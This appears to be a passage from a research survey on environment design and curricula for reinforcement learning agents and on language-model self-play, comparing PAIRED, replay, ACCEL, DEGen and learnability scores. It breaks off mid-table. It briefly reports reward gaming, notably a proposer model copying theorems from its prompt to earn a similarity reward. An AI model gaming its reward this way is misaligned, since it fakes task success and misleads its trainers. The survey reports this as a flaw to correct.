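In the 2020 experiments, students trained with PAIRED solved two difficult hand-designed test mazes, Labyrinth and Maze, in 40% and 18% of trials. Students trained with minimax solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained with domain randomization solved Labyrinth in 0%. The methods differed much less on easier tests, such as random mazes with an unusual number of walls.

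Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten trials each, so 40% means 20 successes out of 50. The gap between PAIRED and minimax is still probably due to the reward, because Dennis and colleagues created the minimax version by removing the antagonist, kept the same design for the adversary, and tuned the settings of both methods equally. In the hopper experiment, the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable even at full strength, unlike the minimax adversary.

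### Language models that write problems

Much of the work on learned task sources since 2025 trains language models to write problems. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and the proposer's reward depends on how the solver did.

In *Absolute Zero*, one model plays both parts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have it write short Python programs with inputs, and a computer runs each program to find the output. The solver then sees part of the result and must work out the rest: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

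$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times.

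Like the PAIRED adversary, the proposer has no direct information about how the solver is doing. For most tasks, its prompt contains the task type, a few earlier tasks, and an instruction to write something different. But the proposer and the solver share their weights, so whatever the model learns by solving problems also changes the problems it writes. In PAIRED, the protagonist's learning affects the adversary only through the reward.

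Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use two separate models, a Challenger and a Solver, which start as copies of the same one. The Challenger writes mathematics questions from a fixed prompt. Nothing checks the answers, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with it, the main part of the Challenger's reward is

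$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers to a question agree, and a penalty lowers it for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The Challenger trains first, while the Solver's weights stay fixed. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. The set of questions does not change in response to the Solver during that training.

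Both papers compared their full method with a version in which only the solver trains. *CompassPlay* (2026) later repeated the comparison for the *Absolute Zero* reward, with three training runs of the full method and one of the solver-only version. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Experiment | Student and benchmarks | Before training | Only the solver trains | Both train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
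| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, code and mathematics | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| *CompassPlay* | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| *CompassPlay* | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | OctoThinker-8B, mathematics | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

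For Qwen2.5-7B, training the solver accounts for 5.6 of the 7 points gained. Rewarding the proposer adds the other 1.4, but in the repeated experiment it adds nothing on mathematics. The reward adds more in *R-Zero*: nearly 5 points for the smallest model in the table and about 1.5 for the other two. One likely reason is that the untrained Challenger in *R-Zero* never changes, whereas the proposer in *Absolute Zero* changes with the solver even when it earns no reward. In *R-Zero*, scores eventually fell with longer training.

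The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that regret serves the same purpose in environment design as learnability does for these proposers. Both rewards discourage trivial and impossible tasks, but they differ when the student fails every attempt. *Absolute Zero* then gives the proposer no reward, whereas PAIRED gives its adversary the highest reward if the antagonist can solve the level. Without a second agent, a success rate of zero does not show whether a problem is slightly too hard or has no solution.

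*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) brings back regret without training a second agent. Natasha Jaques co-wrote both this paper and the PAIRED paper. A single language model writes complete practice environments as Python programs, each with a hint, and then attempts them with and without the hint. Its reward for writing an environment is its return with the hint minus its return without it, so the model with the hint takes the antagonist's place. An environment that is impossible even with the hint gets no reward. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method scored 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the strongest method that trained on a fixed set of environments.

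This estimate depends heavily on the hint. If the task were to guess a random ten-digit number and the hint were the number itself, the regret would be almost maximal, but the solver would learn nothing. Liu and colleagues include measures against such reward hacking in their training recipe.

Success rates are also limited because two equally hard problems may not be equally useful to practise. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that the *R-Zero* reward measures only how uncertain the solver is, not whether a problem would teach it to use tools, the skill the paper aims to train. *CompassPlay* replaces the success rate with an estimate of what the solver would learn. For each problem the solver gets right some of the time, it calculates the direction in which training on a correct solution would move the solver's weights. It then does the same for a set of 32 reference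 problems, and the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. On average, this beat the *Absolute Zero* reward by 1.5 points on code and 2.7 on mathematics, though the mathematics scores varied by about as much between runs.

The effect of this reward depended heavily on what the proposer observed. In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems. In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the reference was the proof of a theorem that also appeared in the proposer's prompt. The easiest way to match the reference was to repeat the theorem, and by the 75th round 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. *CompassPlay* suppressed the copying by reducing the reward for proposals that resembled the prompt.

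Other recent systems change what counts as the right difficulty, or who judges the answers. *GenEnv* (2025) trains a simulator to write tasks on which the agent's success rate is close to a chosen target. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the task generator and the solver, so the method can also cover tasks whose answers no program can check. *SWE-growth* (2026), a method for software repair, uses a frozen teacher model as the antagonist and chooses tasks based on the gap between teacher and student. After 12 training steps on the teacher's solutions, the student sometimes succeeded on three of five tasks that it had always failed.

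## What difference remains if both can be described as maximising regret?

A PAIRED adversary's reward is an estimate of regret. The formulas of prioritized level replay contain no regret term, and their designers defended them with an informal argument about learning. Later in 2021, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang et al.) placed both methods in a single game and gave both the aim of maximising regret. According to its theory, if training reaches an equilibrium and the student's levels are the ones with the most regret, the student's worst regret is as low as possible. This result is about the student and leaves open whether the process that picked those levels has an aim.

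### One student and two teachers

The framework, dual curriculum design, has one student and two teachers: a generator of new levels and a curator of existing ones. "Teacher" is only a name for a role in the game, and a random number generator can fill it. Prioritized level replay combines a random generator with a curator. PAIRED and domain randomization both lack a curator, but PAIRED trains its generator while domain randomization uses a random one.

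In each episode, the curator supplies the level with probability $p$ and the generator supplies it with probability $1-p$. If the curator's choice is $\theta^1$ and the generator's is $\theta^2$, the student's payoff is

$$p\,V(\pi,\theta^1) + (1-p)\,V(\pi,\theta^2)$$

Each teacher also has a payoff that depends on the student's policy and the teacher's own levels. For prioritized level replay, Jiang and colleagues set the curator's payoff to regret and the random generator's to a constant.

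Their main theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium of this three-player game, the student is also close to equilibrium in a simpler game against either teacher alone. The more levels a teacher supplies, the closer the student is to equilibrium in the game with that teacher. Neither teacher affects the other's payoff, so each is already choosing its best levels against the student. The equilibrium with either teacher alone is only approximate because the student has to do well on a mixture of both teachers' levels.

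A corollary applies this to a curator that maximises regret and a generator that plays randomly. Let $R^*$ be the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, and let all returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$. At equilibrium,

$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) \;\le\; R^* + 2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training levels are curated, the last term is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. Regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound provides no information. If 95% of the levels are curated, the term is 0.1, and the student's worst regret is within 0.1 of the best possible. Jiang and colleagues used a replay probability of one half, so the bound guarantees nothing about the students they trained with ordinary replay.

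The gap arises because the student also trains on random levels. Suppose some other policy would earn $g$ more than the student's policy on the curated levels. At equilibrium the student cannot gain by switching to it, so after weighting, the loss on the random levels must be at least as large as the gain on the curated ones. With returns between 0 and 1, the weighted loss is at most $1-p$, so $pg \le 1-p$. At $p = 0.95$ this gives $g \le 0.053$, which is somewhat tighter than the published 0.1. The student's regret is highest on the curated levels, so if it could gain little there, its worst-case regret must be close to the lowest possible.

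Three slips in the paper make the result easy to misread. The printed inequality gives a lower limit on the student's worst regret, $R^*$ minus the error term, which holds for every policy, but the proof supports the upper limit given above. The paper also prints the curator's payoff with "argmax", which would make it a policy instead of a number, whereas Samvelyan writes it with "max". In the game, $p$ is the curated share, but after the corollary the paper recommends setting $p$ to 0, which makes sense only if $p$ there means the uncurated share. Jiang repeats this last slip in his thesis.

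Including random levels in training can raise the student's worst regret, as an example from Jiang and colleagues shows. It has two special levels and many ordinary ones, returns range from 0 to 1, and half the training levels are random. Two specialist policies each earn 1 on one special level and 0 everywhere else. Two compromise policies each earn just over 0.5 on one special level, 0 on the other, and just over 0.25 on every ordinary level. A student that picks between the specialists at random has a worst regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But picking between the compromise policies at random earns slightly more on the training mixture, because most random levels are ordinary. In the resulting equilibrium, the student does this and its worst regret is almost 0.75.

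### Why training on fewer levels closes the gap

The error term disappears when $p$ is 1, meaning that the student trains only on curated levels. It still has to attempt new levels so that the curator has some to pick from. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a variant called robust replay, in which the student plays new levels from the random generator and the rule scores them, but only replayed levels change the student's weights. With a replay probability of one half, the student learns from only half of its experience, yet its guarantee at equilibrium is stronger.

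Robust replay also needs a score that is closer to regret. The original score counts results better and worse than the student predicted equally, so a level can score highly just because the student's results on it vary a lot. Jiang and colleagues tried two replacements. Positive value loss sets negative advantage estimates to zero. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the student has achieved on the level and subtracts the return the student currently predicts, averaged over the episode. If the student once earned 0.8 on a maze and predicts 0.3 throughout its latest attempt, the score is 0.5. Both replacements only estimate regret, using what the student has achieved so far.

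### What the theorem assumes about the curator

The corollary assumes that the curator maximises regret, and the proof does not derive this aim from the ranks, temperature and staleness of the replay rule. The proof depends only on which levels the curator supplies, so it would also hold for a list written by hand, as long as those levels had the most regret. The random generator is an even clearer case, because the quantity it maximises in this game is a constant, which every possible choice maximises equally well.

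The actual replay rule also does not meet the corollary's assumption. It can pick only from levels that the random generator has already produced, and it ranks them by an estimate. It also chooses some levels by staleness, which is how long the student has gone without playing them. Jiang and colleagues gave staleness a weight of 0.3 in mazes and 0.7 in a car-racing game, so 70% of replay draws in the racing game depended on staleness rather than on the track's score. The scores still had some influence on these draws, because the buffer favours high-scoring tracks, but a curator that always chose the level with the most regret would not draw levels this way.

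Equilibrium is also an assumption, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that training reaches it. The corollary applies only to regret, but Mitsides and colleagues score levels by learnability, as do many selection rules for language models. The main theorem allows other payoffs, but the guarantee about worst-case regret does not apply to them.

In PAIRED, the payoff in the game corresponds to the adversary's reward in the algorithm. In robust replay, the regret estimate is only an input to a fixed formula. Both favour levels with high estimated regret, but only PAIRED uses the estimate to train the task source.

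### Random search against a trained adversary

The same framework allows for a fourth combination, which Jiang and colleagues call REPAIRED: a trained PAIRED adversary generates levels, and a
 replay mechanism revisits them. Each of the two students has its own buffer. When the adversary builds a new level, both students attempt it without training, and their results update the adversary. The students train only on levels from their buffers. Since both teachers now maximise regret, in theory the protagonist still has the lowest possible worst-case regret at equilibrium when the teachers' levels are mixed.

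Jiang and colleagues tested all four combinations in two environments, with ten training runs each. The table shows average returns on eight kinds of difficult test maze after 250 million training steps and on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits after 5 million steps.

| Generator | Mazes, no replay | Mazes, robust replay | Racing, no replay | Racing, robust replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 (domain randomization) | 0.6 | 341 | 534 |
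| Trained adversary | 0.2 (PAIRED) | 0.4 (REPAIRED) | 19 | 293 |

Replay improved the results with either generator. Replacing the random generator with a trained adversary made them worse in every case. Robust replay beat the original replay rule despite training on half as much data. The original rule averaged 0.5 in the mazes and 408 on the tracks.

In the mazes, students trained with either version of replay needed well under 250 million steps to outperform the PAIRED students that Dennis and colleagues had trained for 3 billion. All of the replay students' levels came from random search and selection. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret in these mazes may depend on only a few features of a level. If so, random draws would find high-regret levels fairly often.

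The comparison with the older result is not exact, because the number of wall pieces differed. The main 2021 experiments allowed 25 pieces per maze, whereas the original PAIRED adversary could place 50. According to Jiang and colleagues, the domain randomization baseline in the original PAIRED experiments had only 25. When they gave both methods 50, domain randomization did better than PAIRED. Some of PAIRED's original advantage may therefore have come from denser mazes rather than from the adversary's training.

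### New structure from random edits

Random search should work less well as levels get larger, because a random draw is less likely to produce useful structure. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, a method that addresses this without training a generator. ACCEL works like robust replay, except that after the student trains on a replayed level, the program makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The student attempts the edited level without training on it, and the program adds it to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

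ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret. If they do, small changes to a high-regret level will often produce another high-regret level, and these changes can accumulate over many rounds. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms, but its levels soon had more walls and longer solutions than those of the other methods, although the score does not reward walls or length.

Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the students on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, though they had trained on mazes of only 15 by 15. ACCEL students solved 53% and robust replay students 25%, while students from the other methods failed. On a simulated two-legged robot walking over rough terrain, ACCEL reached almost 75% of the best possible performance, nearly three times the result of robust replay. Robust replay's guarantee at equilibrium also holds for ACCEL, because the student trains only on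 curated levels.

ACCEL shows that building complex new levels does not require a trained builder. In their comparison of methods, Parker-Holder and colleagues list regret as the objective of ACCEL's curator and no objective for its generator. For PAIRED, they list regret as the generator's objective and none for the curator. ACCEL's algorithm also includes an optional step that updates the editor using the scores. They mostly used random edits, but a version that trained its editor this way would include a learned generator.

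### Replacing training with search

The most direct test of what training the adversary adds would be to keep PAIRED's regret estimate and change only how the source finds levels. Mediratta and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023. They kept both students and the regret estimate but replaced the trained adversary with ACCEL's random edits and replay buffer. The regret estimate, which had been the adversary's reward, now only determined which levels the program kept, replayed and edited.

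The table shows the share of attempts in which students solved 12 kinds of test maze, averaged over five training runs. The entropy bonus rewards the networks for keeping their choices varied.

| Source | Mazes solved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED, original | 21% | 7 points |
| PAIRED's regret with search | 50% | 14 points |
| PAIRED with an entropy bonus | 52% | 13 points |
| ACCEL | 61% | 3 points |

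Search did much better than the original adversary but about as well as an adversary with the entropy bonus. In the walking environment, search also beat the original PAIRED but did worse than ACCEL. Comparing search with the original adversary after the walking experiment, Mediratta and colleagues call the choice of optimiser (search or a trained network) "a significant design factor". In their conclusion, they write that with a well-tuned entropy bonus the choice "only makes a marginal difference". Together, these findings suggest that poor exploration caused much of the original adversary's deficit, and that a trained adversary can overcome it.

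The evidence for either remark is thin. The margins of error are wide, and ACCEL averaged 61% over five runs but 75% over ten runs in a later comparison on the same test mazes. The swap also changed more than the optimiser. The search version keeps a buffer of past levels and trains its students only on levels replayed from it. The paper's text and algorithm give two-student regret as the score, but its list of settings gives positive value loss.

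Mediratta and colleagues also found that a trained adversary can do better than a rule-driven source. On the racing tracks, PAIRED averaged 641 when it used the entropy bonus and its two students also learned to imitate each other, compared with 531 for robust replay. More recently, Mead and colleagues have returned to trained generators for larger environments. They give the generator more frequent rewards and replace the regret estimate with a new one, maximised negative advantage. In their experiments, this combination consistently beat existing methods, by a margin that grew with the size of the environment. Rule-driven sources led in the early 2020s, but we cannot tell from a student's performance which kind of source trained it.

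### The sources compared

The sources still differ in how they arrive at high-regret levels. The replay buffers of Jiang and colleagues held 4,000 mazes or 8,000 tracks, each with a score, and the rule could replay any of them at the next draw. PAIRED keeps no levels, so it can retain information about earlier ones only in its weights. Its mazes eventually became as complex as those that replay selected, but this took many times more updates.

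The table's first four rows cover the properties that "adaptive" can refer to, and the rest cover these differences. "Replay" includes both the original rule and robust replay, and "PAIRED with search" is the version in which random edits replace the adversary.

| | Domain randomization | Replay | ACCEL | PAIRED with search | PAIRED | REPAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the student | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through weight updates | Yes |
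| Computes scores for levels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the training procedure does | Curator only |
| Selects levels by score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Curator only |
| Trained on a reward for its levels | No | No | No | No | Yes | Generator only |
| Speed of adaptation | None | Next draw | Next draw | Next draw | Many updates | Next draw for old levels, many updates for new ones |
| Memory | None | Buffer | Buffer | Buffer | Weights | Buffer and weights |
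| Builds unseen levels | Yes, at random | No, a random generator supplies them | Yes, by random edits | Yes, by random edits | Yes, by a trained policy | Yes, by a trained policy |

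## Do the two sources do in practice what their scores and rewards say?

Replay is meant to select the levels with the most regret, and a PAIRED adversary is meant to build them, but both rely on estimates of regret, and a trained adversary can also fail to maximise its estimate. From 2023 onwards, several groups examined the levels students were getting and found that PAIRED adversaries often ended up building simple levels, while replay buffers held mostly levels the student could already solve.

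### Sparse mazes and simple tracks

A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the available choices, and is zero if the policy always makes the same choice. Mediratta and colleagues tracked the entropy of PAIRED's maze-building adversary and found that it collapsed before training ended, leaving the adversary with a narrow set of designs. When they allowed up to 60 pieces of wall, the mazes became sparser as training went on.

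In a related experiment with 25 pieces of wall, the two students did about equally well on sparse mazes, so the estimated regret, which is the adversary's reward, was close to zero. The adversary was therefore doing badly on its own reward and giving the student little to learn.

Mediratta and colleagues blame the late reward, the constantly changing students and the size of the task. By their count, the adversary must set more than 169 parameters for a maze before it receives any reward. Training can only reinforce choices that the adversary tries. Once its choices have narrowed, it rarely builds a dense maze, so it gets little evidence that dense mazes would bring more reward.

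Training failed differently in car racing. The adversary defines a closed track by placing 12 control points. Early in training, it found tracks where the protagonist did much worse than the antagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler. After 5 million, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

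In this case the adversary did earn its reward. The antagonist's return stayed above the protagonist's throughout, so the estimated regret stayed positive. The true regret must have been high too, since the protagonist was failing on easy tracks. According to Dennis and colleagues, levels should get harder because the protagonist learns to handle the easiest failure, which then stops earning the adversary reward. Here the protagonist did not learn, so the adversary kept earning reward from simple tracks.

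Mediratta and colleagues also tried two remedies that kept the adversary instead of replacing it with search. One was an entropy bonus for all three networks. The other was imitation (behavioural cloning), which penalises a student when its action probabilities differ from the other student's. Only the protagonist imitated in the mazes, while both students did in racing. The table's maze figures are the share of attempts solved on 12 test mazes, from five training runs with 25 pieces of wall. The racing figures are the average return on 20 tracks, from ten training runs.

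| Source | Mazes solved | Racing return |
|---|---|---|
| Robust replay | 64% | 531 |
| PAIRED | 24% | 26 |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% | 220 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% | 498 |
| PAIRED with both | 59% | 641 |

Students trained with the original PAIRED never solved two of the 12 mazes. The entropy bonus alone accounts for most of the improvement in both environments, and in racing it was enough to get training unstuck. The bonus doesn't change the regret estimate, so targeting regret was probably not the main problem.

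But the remedies need tuning for each environment. Two-way imitation with the entropy bonus gave the best result in racing but only 39% in the mazes. In mazes with up to 60 pieces of wall, the entropy bonus worked better without imitation. The 59% may also be slightly too high, because Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings using three of the 12 test mazes.

### What replay buffers contain

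A replay rule has no policy that could collapse, but it depends on its score. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examines the two usual regret estimates, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo. Both compare the student's results with the returns it predicts, but maximum Monte Carlo uses the student's best result so far on the level.

They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses laser range readings to reach a goal without collisions. They ran their best student trained with replay on random levels and collected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. They then ran more attempts on each level and compared the level's scores with the student's success rate $p$ and the level's learnability, $p(1-p)$.

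On solvable levels, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a good estimate of regret should be high where the student usually fails. Maximum Monte Carlo instead correlated slightly with success rate and not at all with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it ranked many mastered levels alongside the useful ones.

In their abstract, Rutherford and colleagues write that the estimates "do not correlate with regret but with success rate". This claim is stronger than their experiment supports. The estimates correlated only slightly with success rate, and they were compared with success rate, learnability and reward, but not with regret itself.

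The contents of the replay buffers are better evidence. Averaged over training, the student's success rate on the stored levels was about 85%, and on the median level it was at least 96%. The average learnability was only 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. Given both averages, the student must have solved roughly 85% of the levels almost every time and the rest almost never, with very few in between. Some of the unsolved levels may have had high regret and others may have been impossible, but these averages don't show how many there were of each.

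For comparison, a student trained with Rutherford and colleagues' method solved 69% of attempts on randomly drawn levels, which had an average learnability of 0.01. The replay buffers therefore seem to have held fewer hopeless levels than a random sample, but hardly more levels at the edge of the student's ability. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different students.

If the scores mainly filter out hopeless levels, replay should help most where random draws are usually impossible, and some evidence supports this. Mead and colleagues trained students on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, where a single unreachable box makes a level impossible. Students trained with domain randomization solved none of the test puzzles, while those trained using replay with maximum Monte Carlo solved 36%. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues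 (2025) adapted both the level and the instructions the student had to follow in it. Their method beat random sampling by the most when few random combinations of level and instructions were solvable.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from poor value estimates, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its return well. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and a student predicts 0.6 on every level, maximum Monte Carlo gives a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on a level the student always solves. On a solvable level the student has never solved, the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The true regrets are 0 and 1, so the score ranks the two levels in the wrong order. Positive value loss has a similar fault because it counts only results better than predicted, which come mostly from successes.

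### Choosing by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures success rates directly. In the robot and maze experiments, the student attempted 5,000 to 25,000 random levels every 50 or 100 updates, without training on them. The method kept the levels with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate on a level, for the next stretch of training. Rutherford and colleagues justify this score as the chance of a success to learn from, $p$, multiplied by the room for improvement, $1-p$. The extra attempts added little time in a fast simulator. With a single robot, training took 46 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for ordinary replay. Foster and colleagues later used the same score to choose problems for language models.

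To test robustness, researchers drew 10,000 random solvable levels and retested each student on the small percentage where it had done worst. With one robot, all the methods, including domain randomization, did about equally well on average, but students trained on learnable levels did best on their worst levels. With four robots, neither replay nor ACCEL beat domain randomization, and choosing levels by learnability beat all three. In standard mazes, most methods performed similarly on hand-designed tests, and students trained on learnable levels again did best on their worst levels.

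These comparisons make domain randomization look stronger than the 2021 experiments did. One possible reason is that Rutherford and colleagues tuned the student's learning algorithm under domain randomization and then used the same settings for every method. They did tune the replay settings separately, using more runs than they did for their own method.

They also tested whether regret itself was the problem. With one robot, they scored levels by the failure rate, $1-p$, and used only levels known to be solvable, so the score was nearly equal to true regret. It did about as well as learnability. Without that restriction, the same score did badly because it favoured impossible levels. So regret was a good target in this environment, but the usual estimates of it were poor. Replay also improved when they replaced maximum Monte Carlo with learnability.

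The exact shape of the learnability formula mattered less. A simpler version gave the same score to every level that the student solved some but not all of the time. In two environments, it still beat the methods that used regret estimates, though by a smaller margin than $p(1-p)$ did. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels that the student always or never solves.

A low success rate can make a goal look too hard when the student has hardly attempted it. Mitsides and colleagues found this in Craftax, a survival game, where students ignored a level's goal and collected the easy rewards available early in the game. They added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the student's recent average return in the main game. Their full system, which included this bonus, achieved a mean return 17% higher than the strongest baseline.

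### Regret that training cannot remove

A source with a perfect measure of regret can also stop teaching. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong side earns −1. The student can only guess, so its expected return is 0. The best policy for either maze alone would earn 1, so the regret is 1 in both.

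This regret is irreducible, because any policy that does better in one maze does worse in the other. The student can also practise on ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns nothing, so the regret there is at most 0.9. A source that always picks the maze with the highest regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, even if the student has not learned to solve any ordinary maze.

The equilibrium theorems still hold in this example. They guarantee only that the student's worst regret is as low as possible, and here the lowest possible value is 1. A student that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze meets this standard just as well as one that solves every ordinary maze.

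Beukman and colleagues then gave robust replay exact regret scores. It trained the student almost entirely on T-mazes, and the student did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another experiment, the student had to pull the right one of 64 levers. The source could show or hide the answer, and hiding it made the rewards ten times larger. Robust replay almost always chose levels with hidden answers. Its students got about one in 64 right on those levels, the best possible result, but they also failed when the answer was visible.

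Their repair is called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), and it works in stages:

1. Train the student on the highest-regret levels until its regret stops falling.
2. Fix the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Repeat the process on levels that the student can tell apart from the earlier ones.

If each stage of ReMiDi reaches equilibrium, the overall worst-case regret provably stays as low as possible, and the worst regret on the remaining levels never rises from one stage to the next. In the lever experiment, students trained with ReMiDi matched the replay students on hidden answers and were always right on visible ones. On a simulated walking robot called Ant, ReMiDi scored 257 and robust replay scored −50.

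The method requires knowing which situations could have arisen on earlier levels. Beukman and colleagues calculated this exactly in their experiments, but that may be impractical in a larger environment. They also designed the experiments to contain irreducible regret, and acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly, they suggest, because regret estimates are imperfect.

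Some of the imperfect scores would also fail on the T-mazes. Once the student has guessed correctly, maximum Monte Carlo gives 1 − 0 = 1. Learnability gives its highest possible score, 0.25, because a student that guesses succeeds half the time.

### Building the maze as the student explores

In 2026, Mead and colleagues tested their learned generator on the standard mazes and on a version with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes with a door, the student can walk around the door, so mazes that require the key are rare and also the hardest to learn.

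When Mead and colleagues tested students on mazes that required a key, those trained with PAIRED did extremely poorly. This is much as the locked-door example in PAIRED's theory would suggest, since both students fail these mazes and the adversary therefore gets no reward for building them.

Their first change was a new estimate, maximised negative advantage. Positive value loss is high when the student does better than it predicted, but on a hard level the student is more likely to do worse. The new estimate therefore looks for episodes in which the student got into a promising position and then failed to make use of it. Over $n$ steps from time $t$, it is

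$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = V_n^{\max}(s_t) - \left(\sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\right)$$

The bracket contains the rewards the student collected in those steps plus the reward it predicts afterwards. $V_n^{\max}$ is the highest such total reached along the way. For example, a student might predict 0.5 at the start and 0.8 when it comes close to the goal, then take a wrong turn and finish with no reward. Over the whole episode, ignoring discounting, the estimate is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Positive value loss would give this episode a low or zero score.

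The full score averages these estimates over different values of $n$ and every step of the episode. It is based on a lower bound on regret. If the value predictions are accurate and the environment has no randomness, the highest total minus the return predicted at the start cannot exceed the true regret, because a better policy could at least have reached the promising position. In the example, this bound is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The estimate subtracts the student's actual return instead of the predicted one, so a single unlucky episode can push it above the true regret. If the predictions are too optimistic, an impossible level can get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This rule also removes solvable levels that are still too hard for the student, where the true regret is highest.

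The second change was to have the generator build the maze as the student moves through it. In DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), the student starts in an empty grid and sees a square of 5 by 5 tiles in front of it. Whenever unfilled tiles come into view, the generator fills them before the student takes its next step. Each of the generator's choices can then earn the part of the score that comes from the student's next few steps, instead of all the reward coming at the end. The generator also doesn't build parts of the maze that the student never sees. Unlike PAIRED's adversary, it reacts to where the student goes within an episode.

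The table shows the share of test levels that students solved, averaged over eight training runs. "Old" means maximum Monte Carlo and "new" means maximised negative advantage.

| Training levels | Domain randomization | Replay, old | Replay, new | ACCEL, old | ACCEL, new | DEGen, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 13 × 13 | 76% | 83% | 92% | 86% | 91% | 96% |
| Key mazes, 13 × 13 | 52% | 29% | 84% | 72% | 90% | 93% |
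| Key mazes, 17 × 17 | – | – | 77% | – | 57% | 78% |
| Key mazes, 21 × 21 | – | – | 43% | – | 31% | 80% |
| Sokoban, 9 × 9 | 0% | 36% | 36% | 51% | 21% | 49% |

DEGen's results depended on both changes. A generator that built the whole maze in advance, with the new estimate as its reward, produced students that solved only 34% of ordinary mazes and 8% of key mazes. When DEGen used either of the older estimates as its reward, its students did no better than those trained on random mazes, and usually did worse.

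In the key mazes, selecting levels by the older estimates also worked worse than choosing them at random. Replay with maximum Monte Carlo solved 29% and replay with positive value loss only 3%, while domain randomization solved 52%. The 2024 criticism of these scores is therefore harder to dismiss as a quirk of the robot simulator, and the scores must have some effect besides filtering out hopeless levels.

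Learned generators can now match selection, at least in these environments. DEGen led replay with the new estimate by 4 percentage points in the ordinary mazes. In the key mazes, its lead was 9 points, then 1, then 37 as the grid grew. In Sokoban, ACCEL with the old estimate did slightly better than DEGen. Mead and colleagues suggest that ACCEL benefits there because it can add or remove a box and its target together, which raises the difficulty gradually.

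DEGen also took about 26 hours to train, against about 7 for replay. Every student received the same number of updates rather than the same computing time, which favours the slower method. Mead and colleagues conclude that replay may be better in small environments.

Learners trained on levels chosen by learnability, a method that had done very well in 2024, solved 88% of the ordinary mazes, 68% of the key mazes and 2% of the Sokoban puzzles. Learnability uses only an episode's final outcome, and Mead and colleagues suggest that this may not be enough when a few features make some levels much harder than the rest.

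*PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much the student's weights change in a provisional update after an episode on it. This requires neither an estimate of regret nor further attempts at the level. But a large change is not always an improvement. In the T-mazes, for instance, updates could keep pushing the student towards the left and then back towards the right.

### What each source tracks

The table below applies the definitions to five kinds of level where success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The PAIRED column assumes two equally good students and two attempts by the antagonist. "Guesswork" means the student cannot tell the level from another with the opposite answer.

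| Level | True regret | Maximum Monte Carlo, accurate predictions | Maximum Monte Carlo, student always predicts 0.6 | Learnability | PAIRED's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
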